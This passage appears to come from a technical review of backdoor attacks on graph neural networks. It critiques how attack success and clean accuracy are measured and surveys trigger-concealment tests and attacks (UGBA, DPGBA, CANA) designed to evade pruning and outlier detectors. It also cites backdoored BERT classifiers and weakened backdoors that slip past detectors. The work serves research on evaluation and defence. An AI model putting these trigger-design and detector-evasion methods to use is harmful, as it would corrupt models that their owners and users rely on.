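The attack's ASR is about the same on all three datasets, but poisoning the training data adds 58 points to the clean model's rate on Twitter, 27 on Bitcoin and 23 on COLLAB. Zhang and colleagues explain that Bitcoin and Twitter have only two classes, so every error on these graphs counts as a success. In COLLAB, errors tend to fall in the target class because it has the most training graphs.

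Overall clean accuracy can hide a rise in errors on one class. On Twitter, the share of fake accounts that the model misclassified as genuine without a trigger rose by 9 points, but overall clean accuracy fell by only 2, so the model must have become better at recognising genuine accounts.

Text classifiers provide a more extreme case. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, tested attacks that rewrite a sentence in a particular style, such as that of poetry or the Bible, as the trigger. On a hate-speech dataset, the poetry trigger had an ASR of 90.0% against a backdoored BERT language model and 88.6% against a clean one. Some rewritten sentences no longer resembled the training data, and for others the rewriting had changed the correct label. With an ordinary inserted trigger, the clean model's rate was 8 to 9%.

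Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference:

$$\text{ASRD} = |\text{ASR}(f_b) - \text{ASR}(f_c)|$$

It is safer to report both rates. The absolute value of their difference would increase even if an attack made the trigger less effective, and if a clean model's rate is already 89%, even a perfect backdoor can add only 11 percentage points.

This control matters for single trigger nodes because a clean model might also predict some of the target links. When Sun and colleagues connect one node to both ends of an unlinked pair, the pair gains a common neighbour, and message passing makes the two nodes' vectors more alike. If the attack targets a fixed model, $f_b$ and $f_c$ are the same model, so the difference is always zero. A fairer comparison in that case is to attach a node with ordinary features to the same victims.

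### A full test protocol

A protocol for node classification that takes care of these problems could run as follows:

1. Split the nodes into training and test sets before building the attack, and keep the test nodes from the attacker.
2. Train a clean and a backdoored model with the same architecture, settings, split and random seed, so that they differ only in the poisoning.
3. Measure both models' accuracy on a graph with no test triggers, overall and for each class.
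4. Attach the trigger to one test node from outside the target class, record both models' predictions, remove it, and go on to the next node.
5. Repeat everything with several seeds and several splits, and report the spread as well as the average.

Published tests usually simplify how they measure attack success and clean accuracy. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) uses 80% of each dataset for training, attaches triggers to half of the test set to measure attack success rate (ASR), and measures clean accuracy on the other half. *Poisoning the Inner Prediction Logic of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) splits its test nodes the same way. If both halves stay in one connected graph, a trigger can change the predictions for "clean" nodes nearby.

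The ASR can also depend on how many test nodes carry triggers at once. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Heterogeneous Graph Backdoor Attack*, tested this on graphs with several types of nodes and edges. They attached triggers to one test node at a time, then to 1% of the test nodes at once, and so on up to 100%. As the share of triggered nodes grew, the ASR rose steadily for some combinations of attack and model and fell steadily for others. They suspect that nearby triggers reinforce each other in some cases and send conflicting signals in others, and they now test one node at a time.

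When victims share a trigger node, the number attached during a test affects the measured attack success, even if the victims are far apart, because each extra link weakens the trigger node's influence in a graph convolutional network. Attaching all the victims at once could therefore underestimate how well the attack works on a single victim.

Including nodes that already belong to the target class usually inflates the ASR. Suppose there are seven classes of equal size, the trigger works on 60% of nodes outside the target class, and 95% of target-class nodes keep their label. Counting all nodes raises the ASR from 60% to 65%. *BadImplant* (Khan, Miah and Bi, 2026) attaches triggers to all test graphs, including those in the target class, but this hardly affects its results because its ASRs are close to 100%.

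Repeated runs matter most for the clean accuracy drop because it is often small. Khan and colleagues report a drop of 3.34 points on ENZYMES, a set of 600 protein graphs. They tested on 120 of those graphs, so the drop amounts to four graphs. Sun and colleagues average five runs, as does *GRAFT*. Dai and colleagues average over three model architectures, which is a good test of whether an attack transfers but does not show how much results vary between runs. Their kind of average can also obscure differences between architectures, since an average ASR of 90% could come from two models at 100% and one at 70%.

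### One operating point or a curve

A result such as "90% ASR, one-point drop in clean accuracy" describes an attack at one poisoning rate and with one trigger. If one attack reaches 95% ASR with a 3-point drop and another reaches 85% with a 0.5-point drop, neither is clearly better. To compare them, a researcher can vary the poisoning rate, plot each attack's ASR against its drop in clean accuracy, and compare the curves at the same drop.

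Chen, Li and colleagues provide the data for such a curve on graphs with one type of node. They averaged five attacks over three datasets and three models. The budget is the number of nodes and edges the attacker adds, as a percentage of those in the training set.

| Attack budget | ASR | Clean accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 66.1% | 0.40 |
| 3% | 87.3% | 0.85 |
| 5% | 90.2% | 1.30 |
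| 10% | 92.7% | 2.59 |

Going from 1% to 3% raises ASR by 21 points and lowers accuracy by less than half a point, while going from 5% to 10% raises ASR by less than 3 points and lowers accuracy by 1.3 points.

*BadImplant* shows what happens when an attacker keeps poisoning after the ASR has reached its ceiling. Khan and colleagues used a ready-made version of CIFAR-10 in which each photograph is a graph, and planted several triggers in one model, each with its own target class. Each trigger is a random subgraph, joined to the host graph by one edge. As the number of triggers rose from three to ten, the average ASR stayed at 99.9% and the clean accuracy drop grew from 0.75 to 3.13 points. (Their text gives 3.3% for ten triggers, but the accuracies in their table, 52.56% and 49.43%, differ by 3.13.)

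The cause may be the number of poisoned graphs rather than the number of triggers. For each trigger, Khan and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training graphs in every class except the target, so ten triggers meant far more poisoned graphs than three. They also varied the poisoning rate with three triggers, which allows a comparison. The third column assumes ten classes of equal size and no graph poisoned twice.

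| Triggers | Poisoning rate per trigger, within each non-target class | Poisoned share of all training graphs | Clean accuracy drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 13.5% | 0.75 |
| 5 | 5% | 22.5% | 1.18 |
| 3 | 10% | 27% | 1.39 |
| 8 | 5% | 36% | 2.46 |
| 3 | 15% | 40.5% | 2.66 |
| 10 | 5% | 45% | 3.13 |
| 3 | 20% | 54% | 4.53 |

The drop in clean accuracy closely follows the total share of poisoned graphs, regardless of the number of triggers. Most of that poisoning was unnecessary, since with three triggers and a poisoning rate of only 1%, every attack success rate (ASR) was already above 99.7%, and clean accuracy dropped by 0.52 points. Trigger size made little difference. Triggers of two or three nodes still had ASRs of at least 99%, with a drop of 0.39 points in clean accuracy.

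In *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) plotted full curves of attack success rate (ASR) against the drop in clean accuracy on six image datasets. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker changes only the labels of some training images. The trigger therefore has to be something that already occurs in the images, so it also appears in clean test images and causes errors there. All the earlier methods tested in the paper needed a larger accuracy drop to reach a higher ASR. FLIP, one of the strongest, often lost more than 8 points of accuracy on average before its ASR passed 50%.

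The GCB attack trains an image generator to find a natural variation within each class, such as background colour, that a network can easily tell apart. The attacker relabels the training images that show this variation most strongly, then uses the generator to add it to other images at test time. On all six datasets, GCB reached an attack success rate of at least 90%, and clean accuracy dropped by at most one point.

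GCB still seems to face the trade-off that Xu and colleagues say it breaks, though in a milder form. On CIFAR-100, its ASR fell from 96.7% to 45.9% when they cut the poisoning rate from 1% to 0.1%. In a test on images with several labels each, an older method had a higher ASR than GCB (87.5% against 67.5%) but much lower precision on the class it attacked (74.8% against 93.5%).

The result agrees with the theory that a trigger which is easy to separate reduces accuracy less, and there is no obvious reason this should hold only for images. The numbers, however, may not carry over to graphs. A poisoning rate of 0.1% on CIFAR-10 still gives the attacker 45 images, but Cora has only 120 labelled training nodes outside any given target class, so even 1% is about one node. GCB can also redraw a whole image, whereas a trigger node affects its victim only through message passing. Finally, one test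 image does not change the prediction for another, so image experiments cannot reveal the interference that Chen, Li and colleagues found.

### When a low attack success rate is enough

These comparisons are based on the assumption that the attacker wants the highest possible ASR, which Riaz and Yu (2026) question in *Low-ASR Backdoors*. They start with an image classifier that has a strong backdoor and train it on triggered images with their correct labels until the ASR falls into a chosen low range. Accuracy on clean images stays about the same.

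Four detectors recognised the original backdoored models and missed the weakened ones. One of them, *DeBackdoor* (2025), searches for a trigger with a high "continuous" ASR:

$$\text{cASR} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{x} \frac{1}{1+e^{-\kappa\,\delta(x)}}$$

Here $b$ is the number of test images, and $\delta(x)$ is the probability the model gives the target class on the triggered image minus the highest probability it gives any other class. With a very large $\kappa$, each image counts as 1 or 0 and the formula becomes the ordinary ASR. A smaller $\kappa$ gives an image partial credit when the attack almost succeeds, which makes the search easier. On CIFAR-10, the detector found a cASR of 0.91 for the strong backdoor, 0.16 for the weakened one and 0.11 for a clean model.

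The weakened backdoor is still useful because Riaz and Yu's attacker keeps a copy of the model and can test inputs privately. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, 50 attempts would have a 92% chance of at least one success. The attacker can also adjust an input step by step. When a triggered image failed, about two steps were enough to reach the target class, compared with about 30 for clean images on a clean model. That comparison changes both the image and the model, so it does not show how much of the gap comes from the backdoor. Triggered images on a clean model would have been a better control.

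Riaz and Yu tested only image classifiers, but the argument could apply to graphs when the attacker supplies the model or a prompt and has many possible victims. Someone with 50 fake accounts, for example, may need only one to pass as genuine. An attacker with a single victim could try different features for the trigger node. Both attackers need a copy of the model and enough of the graph around the victim to predict whether an attempt will succeed. An attacker who only poisons training data has no such copy, so they would have to test trigger nodes on the live graph, where a defender might find them.

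## How the concealment of a trigger node is measured

Whether a trigger node goes undetected in a live graph depends on what the person maintaining the graph can see and what they compute. Researchers can choose from about ten measures of concealment, and the same node can score well on one and badly on another. Most experiments with these measures used three-node triggers or attacks that add thousands of nodes, so the results don't carry over directly to a single trigger node.

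### Counting nodes and edges

The simplest measure of concealment is a count of what the attacker adds to the graph. An inspector can use this count only by comparing the graph with an earlier copy, which exposes even a single addition. Without a copy, or in a graph that gains thousands of genuine nodes a day, the inspector learns almost nothing from the count.

A small count of added nodes or edges can also mislead. A trigger size of one means one node per trigger, so an attacker who poisons 160 training nodes and gives each its own trigger adds 160 nodes. If all the victims share one trigger node, as in Sun and colleagues' attack, the graph gains one node but many edges. Chen, Li and colleagues call their attack stealthy partly because it adds no nodes and needs only one new edge to activate. SPEAR, the attack that *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* describes, adds neither nodes nor edges,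 but an inspector could still find the features it alters.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (2018), Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann argued early on that limiting the number of changes is not enough, because the altered graph should also look realistic. Their attack changed the links and features of existing nodes, and they proposed one test for the links and one for the features.

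### Degree

Anyone who can see the graph can see a node's degree, which is its number of links. In many real networks, the number of nodes with $d$ links is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, a pattern known as a power law. Zügner and colleagues estimate the exponent as

$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\frac{1}{2}}\right]^{-1}$$

where the sum covers the $n$ nodes with at least $d_{\min}$ links. They then compare two explanations of the degrees before and after the attack, one with a separate exponent for each graph and one with a shared exponent:

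$$\Lambda = 2\,\big(\ell_{\text{separate}} - \ell_{\text{shared}}\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the explanation fits the data better. The test allows a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. This threshold is very strict, since two random samples from the same power law would fail the test 95% of the time.

The test is still weak at detecting a single added node, because it compares whole graphs. For example, a graph might have 1,000 nodes, of which 700 have three links, 250 have six and 50 have fifteen. An attacker adds one node and links it to some of the three-link nodes. With $d_{\min}=1$ and the standard likelihood for a power law, the change passes if the new node has at most 15 links. With 50 links, $\Lambda$ is 0.034 and the change fails. But in a graph of 100,000 nodes with the same proportions, $\Lambda$ is about 0.0003, so the 50-link node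 passes easily, although it has more than three times as many links as any genuine node.

An inspector could find a trigger node with unusually many links by sorting the nodes by degree, without an earlier copy of the graph. A trigger node with one link would be hard to spot this way in a citation network, where many papers have few links. But among accounts that all have dozens of links, it would stand out at the bottom of the list.

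### Features that occur together

The feature test is for features that are either on or off, such as the words in a paper. Zügner and colleagues point out that two words may each be common but never appear together, so a paper that suddenly contains both looks odd even though the frequency of each word has barely changed. Their test starts from the set $S_u$ of features that node $u$ had originally, and gives a new feature $i$ the score

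$$p(i \mid S_u) = \frac{1}{|S_u|}\sum_{j\in S_u}\frac{E_{ij}}{d_j}$$

$E_{ij}$ is 1 if features $i$ and $j$ have occurred together in some node and 0 otherwise, and $d_j$ is the number of features that have occurred together with $j$. The score is the probability of picking $i$ by first choosing one of the node's features at random and then choosing at random from the features that have occurred together with it. The new feature passes if its score is more than half the highest possible score.

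Suppose a paper contains "bayesian", which has occurred with four other words, and "model", which has occurred with ten. A word that has occurred with both of them scores (1/4 + 1/10)/2 = 0.175, and the threshold is half of that, 0.0875. A word that has occurred only with "bayesian" scores 0.125 and passes, while one that has occurred only with "model" scores 0.05 and fails, because "model" occurs with so many words that occurring with it is weak evidence that a word fits the paper. For papers on neural networks, the words that the attack favoured included "bayesian" and "inference" when they had to pass this test, and "david" and "averages" when they did not.

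The inspector needs clean data to learn which features belong together. The test also needs adapting for a trigger node, which has no original features. The inspector could check each of the node's features against the others. A node with several rare features, like the one Sun and colleagues use, could easily contain a pair that has never occurred before. The test doesn't work for the features of a text-attributed graph, because a language model gives every node a value for every feature.

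### Similarity across an edge

Cosine similarity needs no clean copy, no labels and no on/off features. For the feature vectors of two linked nodes it is

$$\cos(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\lVert x_u\rVert\,\lVert x_v\rVert}$$

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Dai and colleagues built a defence on it called Prune, which cuts the edges with the lowest similarity, about 10% of the total. A stricter version, Prune+LD, also discards the labels of the nodes at either end of the cut edges, since some of those labels may be false.

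They then designed an attack, UGBA, that gets past both. It works as follows:

1. The attacker trains a GCN, groups the nodes of each non-target class into clusters, and poisons typical nodes that have few links. A false label on a well-connected node would disturb the predictions for many neighbours, which might draw attention. (The paper gives each node a score that rises with its distance from the cluster's centre and with its degree, then speaks of picking the highest scores. Given the stated aim, this is presumably a slip for the lowest.)
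2. A small neural network, the generator, takes the features of the node to be attacked and produces the features and internal links of a trigger.
3. The attacker trains the generator to make a stand-in GCN put triggered nodes in the target class. A penalty of $\max(0,\, T - \cos(x_j, x_k))$ applies to each edge inside the trigger and to the edge that joins it to the victim, so similarities below the threshold $T$ cost the generator something.
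4. The stand-in model keeps training on the poisoned data between the generator's updates, so the triggers have to work on a model that is learning from them.

Dai and colleagues compared UGBA with GTA, Xi and colleagues' generated trigger, which has no such penalty. They poisoned 10 nodes in Cora, 40 in Pubmed (another citation graph), 80 in Flickr (a graph of images) and 160 in OGB-arxiv, using triggers of up to three nodes. Each entry below gives the attack success rate (ASR), then the clean accuracy, both as percentages averaged over three model architectures with five runs each.

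| Dataset | Attack | No defence | Prune | Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GTA | 90.3 / 82.9 | 17.6 / 83.1 | 18.4 / 80.2 |
| Cora | UGBA | 97.0 / 83.9 | 98.9 / 82.7 | 95.3 / 79.9 |
| Pubmed | GTA | 86.6 / 85.1 | 28.1 / 85.1 | 22.0 / 83.8 |
| Pubmed | UGBA | 92.3 / 85.1 | 92.9 / 85.1 | 93.1 / 83.8 |
| Flickr | GTA | 88.6 / 45.7 | 0.0 / 42.7 | 0.0 / 45.0 |
| Flickr | UGBA | 97.4 / 46.1 | 90.3 / 43.0 | 96.8 / 42.1 |
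| OGB-arxiv | GTA | 75.0 / 65.5 | 0.0 / 64.0 | 0.0 / 64.3 |
| OGB-arxiv | UGBA | 96.6 / 64.1 | 93.1 / 62.6 | 91.0 / 63.2 |

The similarity penalty is effective against an inspector who prunes by similarity. Without a defence, UGBA's largest drop in clean accuracy is 1.4 points, on OGB-arxiv. Pruning an unattacked graph lowers accuracy by 3.3 to 3.4 points on every dataset except Pubmed, which is more than the backdoor does when there is no defence.

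The averages hide a weaker result on Flickr with Prune, where the ASR was about 99% or higher for two of the architectures but 72% for the third, a network with attention, and varied widely between runs. The test also favours the attacker, because UGBA's penalty kept the similarity of the trigger edges at or above the level where Prune began cutting. UGBA's threshold was 0.5 on three datasets and 0.8 on OGB-arxiv, while Prune's cut-offs were around 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8. A real attacker would have to guess the cut-off, though Dai and colleagues suggest that the average similarity of the graph's edges is a good guide.

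They also varied the trigger size on OGB-arxiv, which gives a rare direct look at a trigger of one node:

| Trigger size | ASR, no defence | ASR, Prune | ASR, Prune+LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.0% | 77.7% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 94.5% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 94.4% | 95.1% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 94.6% | 94.2% |
| 5 | 97.8% | 93.8% | 89.0% |

Dai and colleagues interpret this as ASR rising with trigger size, but nearly all of the rise occurs between one node and two. The single node was less effective even before the Prune+LD defence was applied, and the defence reduced its ASR the most, by 18 points, compared with 5 for two nodes.

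The geometry of the constraint may explain part of the gap. With a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, a trigger node can be at most 37 degrees from its victim. Because the threshold applies to each edge separately, a second trigger node attached to the first can be up to 74 degrees from the victim, a cosine of 0.28, and still influence it in a two-layer model. A lone trigger node has to both resemble the victim and change the model's prediction for it.

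Prune has since become a common test of concealment. *Towards Effective, Stealthy, and Persistent Backdoor Attacks Targeting Graph Foundation Models*, for example, measures stealth by the attack success rate that remains after a similar removal of edges and by clean accuracy, although clean accuracy does not measure how easy the trigger is to find.

### Homophily and injected nodes

Researchers studying ordinary attacks on trained models had found the same problem a year before UGBA. In *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) compared attacks that add nodes at test time with attacks that change existing edges. They proved for a simplified model that adding nodes can do at least as much damage on an equal or smaller budget, because the attacker can choose the new nodes' features. But in the case they analysed, each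 step in optimising these features makes the new node less similar to its target.

They measure the result with a score for each node, its homophily:

$$h_u = \cos\Big(\sum_{j\in\mathcal{N}(u)}\frac{x_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_u}},\; x_u\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{N}(u)$ is the set of $u$'s neighbours. An attack is "homophily unnoticeable" if the distribution of these scores over the whole graph shifts by no more than a set amount. For a trigger node with one link, the sum contains only the victim's features, so the score is just the cosine similarity across that link. The victim's own score moves less the more neighbours it has. As with degrees, a distribution over thousands of nodes hardly registers one addition, so an inspector looking for a single trigger node should check individual scores.

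Chen, Yang and colleagues test concealment by running attacks against defences that cut edges between dissimilar nodes. Their method, HAO, adds a reward for the injected nodes' homophily to the attacker's objective. Against such defences on Cora, a standard attack called PGD lowered accuracy only from 85.7% to 83.1%, while PGD with HAO lowered it to 52.6%. Each figure is for whichever defence kept accuracy highest. On models without a defence, HAO made the attacks slightly weaker.

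An attacker can avoid the problem by injecting copies of real nodes. In *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024), the injected nodes were real users taken from other graphs in the dataset, with their features unchanged. No attacked test graph had a homophily score below the range found in the training graphs, and for some models, larger attacks raised homophily. A copied node is also likely to pass a check for unusual features, but the attacker can no longer choose its features freely, which is what made adding nodes so powerful.

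### Outlier scores

Cosine similarity ignores the length of a vector. If an attacker multiplies all of a trigger node's features by ten, its similarity to the victim stays the same, but its effect on the victim in the first layer grows tenfold. *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) found that UGBA's generator exploits this insensitivity to length. In a two-dimensional projection of Pubmed's node features, the trigger nodes of GTA and UGBA lay far from the genuine nodes.

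Zhang, Dai and colleagues used DOMINANT, an existing outlier detector, as a defence. It trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses the graph's features and links and then reconstructs them. Because most of the training data are normal, the autoencoder reconstructs unusual nodes poorly, so the reconstruction error serves as the outlier score. The method needs only the graph as it stands, triggers included. Before training, they removed the 3% of nodes with the highest scores, and at test time they removed nodes that scored above the same threshold.

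On Pubmed, with 40 poisoned nodes and three-node triggers, UGBA's ASR fell from 92.3% to 0 and GTA's from 86.6% to 0, while clean accuracy stayed at about 85%. Zhang and colleagues' random-subgraph attack has two versions, one that takes its features from real nodes and one that imitates those features statistically. Both kept almost all of their ASR, but it was only about 30% to start with. An ASR of exactly zero is a little odd, since a model with 85% accuracy should put a few nodes in the target class by mistake. The calculation may count every victim whose trigger is gone as a failed attack.

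The 3% threshold removes more genuine nodes than trigger nodes. The Pubmed training graph has about 15,800 genuine nodes and at most 120 trigger nodes, so the defence removes nearly 480 nodes, at least three quarters of them genuine. In Cora with a single trigger node, it would remove 81 nodes to catch one. This is acceptable for an owner who only wants a clean training set, and accuracy stays stable despite the lost nodes. It would be less acceptable on a social network, where 80 genuine users would lose their accounts.

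Zhang, Dai and colleagues designed an attack called DPGBA to get past their own defence. It uses the same kind of generator as UGBA but trains it against a detector, as in a generative adversarial network. The detector learns to distinguish trigger nodes from genuine ones, while the generator learns to produce trigger nodes that the detector classifies as genuine. The detector's genuine examples include only nodes with ordinary reconstruction errors, because otherwise the generator could succeed by imitating the outliers that every real dataset contains.

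Triggers that look normal are harder for the victim's model to learn, so the generator has two more aims. It should give different victims similar internal vectors once they carry a trigger, and those vectors should resemble the ones of genuine target-class nodes. The full objective is

$$\min_{\theta_g}\max_{\theta_d}\; \mathcal{L}_T + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_D + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_E$$

where $\theta_g$ and $\theta_d$ are the weights of the generator and the detector. $\mathcal{L}_T$ is the attack loss, with extra weight on nodes that are hard to attack, $\mathcal{L}_D$ measures how well the detector does, and $\mathcal{L}_E$ covers the two aims about internal vectors. Raising $\alpha$ makes the triggers look more normal and lowers the ASR when there is no defence.

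The next table shows averages over the same three architectures, again with triggers of up to three nodes. The budgets were 160 poisoned nodes for Flickr and 565 for OGB-arxiv, both larger than in the UGBA experiments.

| Dataset | UGBA's ASR, no defence | UGBA's ASR, outliers removed | DPGBA's ASR, no defence | DPGBA's ASR, outliers removed | Clean accuracy with outliers removed: no attack / DPGBA |
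|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 95.1% | 0% | 96.7% | 93.9% | 83.8% / 83.5% |
| Pubmed | 92.5% | 0% | 92.6% | 91.8% | 85.0% / 85.1% |
| Flickr | 94.9% | 0% | 96.4% | 94.8% | 46.2% / 45.8% |
| OGB-arxiv | 98.2% | 0% | 95.1% | 92.4% | 65.8% / 65.4% |

DPGBA also kept an ASR of at least 90.9% against five other outlier detectors. With UGBA's similarity penalty added, its ASR against Prune was 88.6% to 94.7%, slightly below UGBA's on every dataset. One method can therefore withstand both outlier detection and Prune, at least when they are applied separately and the trigger has up to three nodes. Zhang, Dai and colleagues do not report results for a single node.

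Two years later, *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* reversed the reconstruction criterion by treating an unusually small error as suspicious. Its autoencoder hides one node's features and predicts them from the surrounding nodes. The error can be small for trigger nodes because they tend to form a distinctive pattern that is easy to memorise. On OGB-arxiv, DPGBA's triggers stood out by this score, while GTA's stood out by how strongly they changed their neighbours' predictions. A one-node trigger has no other trigger nodes with which to form such a pattern, but it has to supply all of the influence on the victim itself.

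### Comparing whole neighbourhoods

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Camouflage for Node Injection Attack on Graphs*, wanted a measure that covers features and links together. They define camouflage by a node's ego network, which consists of the node and everything within two steps of it. Injected nodes are well camouflaged if their ego networks follow the same distribution as those of genuine nodes. The measure, GraphFD, turns each ego network into a vector and compares the two groups by their means $\mu$ and covariance matrices $\Sigma$:

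$$\text{GraphFD} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_m\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_m-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_m)^{1/2}\big)$$

The subscript $r$ stands for genuine nodes and $m$ for injected ones. Tao and colleagues also use two simpler measures. The closest attribute distance, CAD, is the distance from an injected node's features to those of the most similar genuine node. "Smooth" is the average distance between a node's features and its neighbours' features. Lower values of all three measures are better for the attacker.

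CANA trains an existing attack against a network that tries to recognise injected ego networks, much as DPGBA later did with triggers. It was tested on part of an Amazon graph of products that customers buy together. The attacks injected about 2,100 nodes into this graph of 10,500.

| Nodes | CAD | Smooth | GraphFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.7 | 1.0 | – |
| PGD | 3.2 | 3.7 | 316 |
| PGD with HAO | 2.5 | 2.8 | 1,712 |
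| PGD with CANA | 2.3 | 2.8 | 124 |
| TDGIA | 3.5 | 4.3 | 791 |
| TDGIA with HAO | 10.9 | 12.1 | 7,391 |
| TDGIA with CANA | 1.5 | 2.5 | 62 |
| G-NIA | 23.4 | 24.4 | 26,750 |
| G-NIA with HAO | 9.6 | 10.5 | 5,067 |
| G-NIA with CANA | 1.5 | 2.1 | 100 |

The measures give conflicting results for PGD. Adding HAO improves its CAD and Smooth scores but makes its GraphFD score five times worse. HAO is meant to make nodes more similar to their neighbours, but by the Smooth measure it makes TDGIA's nodes less similar. This is probably because HAO uses a cosine-like similarity while Smooth uses distance, so longer feature vectors can improve the first and worsen the second. UGBA's similarity measure also ignores vector length.

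G-NIA, designed for attacks with one injected node, comes closest to the case of a single trigger node. Without any defence, it caused about 99% of target nodes to be misclassified. But five standard outlier detectors found 98% of its injected nodes on average, and 91% with HAO. Across those detectors and two other defences, the median misclassification rate was 24%, no higher than on a graph without an attack. With CANA it was 56%. Concealment thus made the attack much weaker, and Tao and colleagues found that too much camouflage lowered its success again.

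GraphFD is poorly suited to scoring a single node. One injected node has no covariance, so $\Sigma_m$ is zero and the formula becomes $\lVert\mu_r - x\rVert^2 + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_r)$, where $x$ is the vector of the node's ego network. Even an exact copy of a genuine node would score well above zero, and the best score would go to a node whose vector equals the genuine mean. CAD avoids this problem because it compares each node with its nearest genuine counterpart.

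### Text

If the nodes carry text, a person can read it, and automatic measures such as BERTScore can compare it with a reference text. BERTScore uses a language model to turn each word of both texts into a vector that depends on its context, then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities. This suits a trigger that alters an existing text, because the original can serve as the reference. A new trigger node has no original, so the inspector has to choose another reference, such as the texts of its neighbours, and the score depends on that choice.

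Readability formulas need no reference. The best known, Flesch reading ease, is

$$206.835 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

Shuffling the words within each sentence does not change the readability score, so nonsensical trigger text can score the same as a genuine abstract. A low score can indicate a string of long technical terms, but genuine abstracts often contain them too.

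Neither measure covers the features that the graph model receives. An attacker who can only write text, as in Xue and colleagues' setting, could still produce a fluent abstract that is encoded as an unusual vector. The inspector would then need to compute an outlier score for the vector as well as have the text read.

### One node, several inspectors

The earlier graph of 1,000 nodes can illustrate these measures together. Each node now has two features, and no genuine feature vector is longer than 1. The victim has features (1, 0) and three neighbours with three links each, and the attacker wants to raise the second feature in the victim's sum. Some genuine nodes elsewhere have features close to (0.8, 0.6). The attacker considers three trigger nodes: a plain one with features (0.8, 0.6) and one link, an enlarged one with features (8, 6) and one link, and a shared one with features (0.8,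 0.6) and links to 50 victims with the same features.

| Measure | Plain | Enlarged | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes added | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine similarity to the victim | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Distance to the nearest genuine node (CAD) | close to 0 | at least 9 | close to 0 |
| Degree test $\Lambda$ (limit 0.004) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.034 |
| Amount added to the victim's second feature in one GCN layer | 0.19 | 1.9 | 0.04 |

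The enlarged, shared and plain trigger nodes all pass a similarity test with a threshold of 0.5. The enlarged node fails any reasonable outlier test, and the shared node fails the degree test. The plain node passes every test, but it moves the victim only a tenth as far as the enlarged node does, so the attack works only if the model has learned to respond to a small shift or the victim was already close to the target class.

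The node count is 1 in every column, so it doesn't distinguish the trigger node that passes all the tests from the two that fail one. Calling a trigger node concealed means little unless the paper specifies what data the inspector has, which score they compute, and how many genuine nodes they would remove to catch one trigger node.

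## Experiments on a fixed model

How much one ordinary-looking node can change a victim's prediction depends on the model. The simplest way to test this is to attack a fixed model, as Chen and colleagues do. Clean accuracy cannot fall while the trigger node is detached, so the trade-off instead depends on the feature budget $q$, the number of features the attacker may switch on. A larger budget makes the attack stronger but the node more conspicuous.

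Attaching the node may still disturb the predictions for the victim's neighbours, which Chen and colleagues do not measure.

### The closed-form trigger

The trigger node starts with no features, and each feature can only be 0 or 1. For each target class, Chen and colleagues look for one set of $q$ features that works on every victim. There are far too many possible sets to try them all, so they simplify the network by dropping the ReLU between its two layers. The two weight matrices then multiply into one:

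$$\tilde{H} = (S')^2 X' \tilde{W}, \qquad \tilde{W} = W^{(0)}W^{(1)}$$

Here $S'$ is the normalised adjacency matrix with the trigger attached, and $X'$ is the feature matrix including the trigger's row. The entry $\tilde{W}_{ic}$ is the amount by which feature $i$ counts towards class $c$. Trigger node $u$ therefore adds

$$s_{vu}\sum_i x_i \tilde{W}_{ic}$$

to victim $v$'s score for class $c$, where $x_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is on and $s_{vu}$ is the trigger's two-layer neighbour weight. The attack succeeds if the target class $t$ ends up with the highest score. To rank the features, Chen and colleagues add up each one's effect on the lead of every class over the target:

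$$\delta_i = \sum_{c}\big(\tilde{W}_{ic} - \tilde{W}_{it}\big)$$

The attacker minimizes $s_{vu}\sum_i x_i\delta_i$. Since $s_{vu}$ is positive and the same for all features, the attacker switches on the $q$ features with the lowest $\delta_i$. This choice depends only on the weights, so the attacker can make it without knowing the victim or the graph and can use the same features against every victim.

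Adding up over the classes is a second shortcut, because the target has to beat every other class and not just their average. Take three classes, with A as the target:

| Feature | Weight for A | Weight for B | Weight for C | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1.5 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | −1.4 | −2.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 |

With a budget of one, the formula selects feature 2, which raises the score for B more than the score for A and so moves victims from class B further from A. With a budget of two, it also selects feature 1, and A then scores 1.9 against 1.4 for B.

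Chen and colleagues compare the formula with three methods that keep the ReLU and use gradients, which measure how the attack loss changes with each feature. They adapt all three from existing attacks and compute the gradients with the trigger attached to training nodes.

- GB-FGSM switches on the most promising feature, recalculates the gradients, and repeats this until the budget runs out.
- GB-PGD lets features take values between 0 and 1 for 100 steps, treats the results as probabilities, draws 20 random sets of features from them and keeps the best set within the budget.
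- GB-IG averages the gradients along a path between a node with no features and one with all of them, then picks the top $q$ at once.

### Attack success at different budgets

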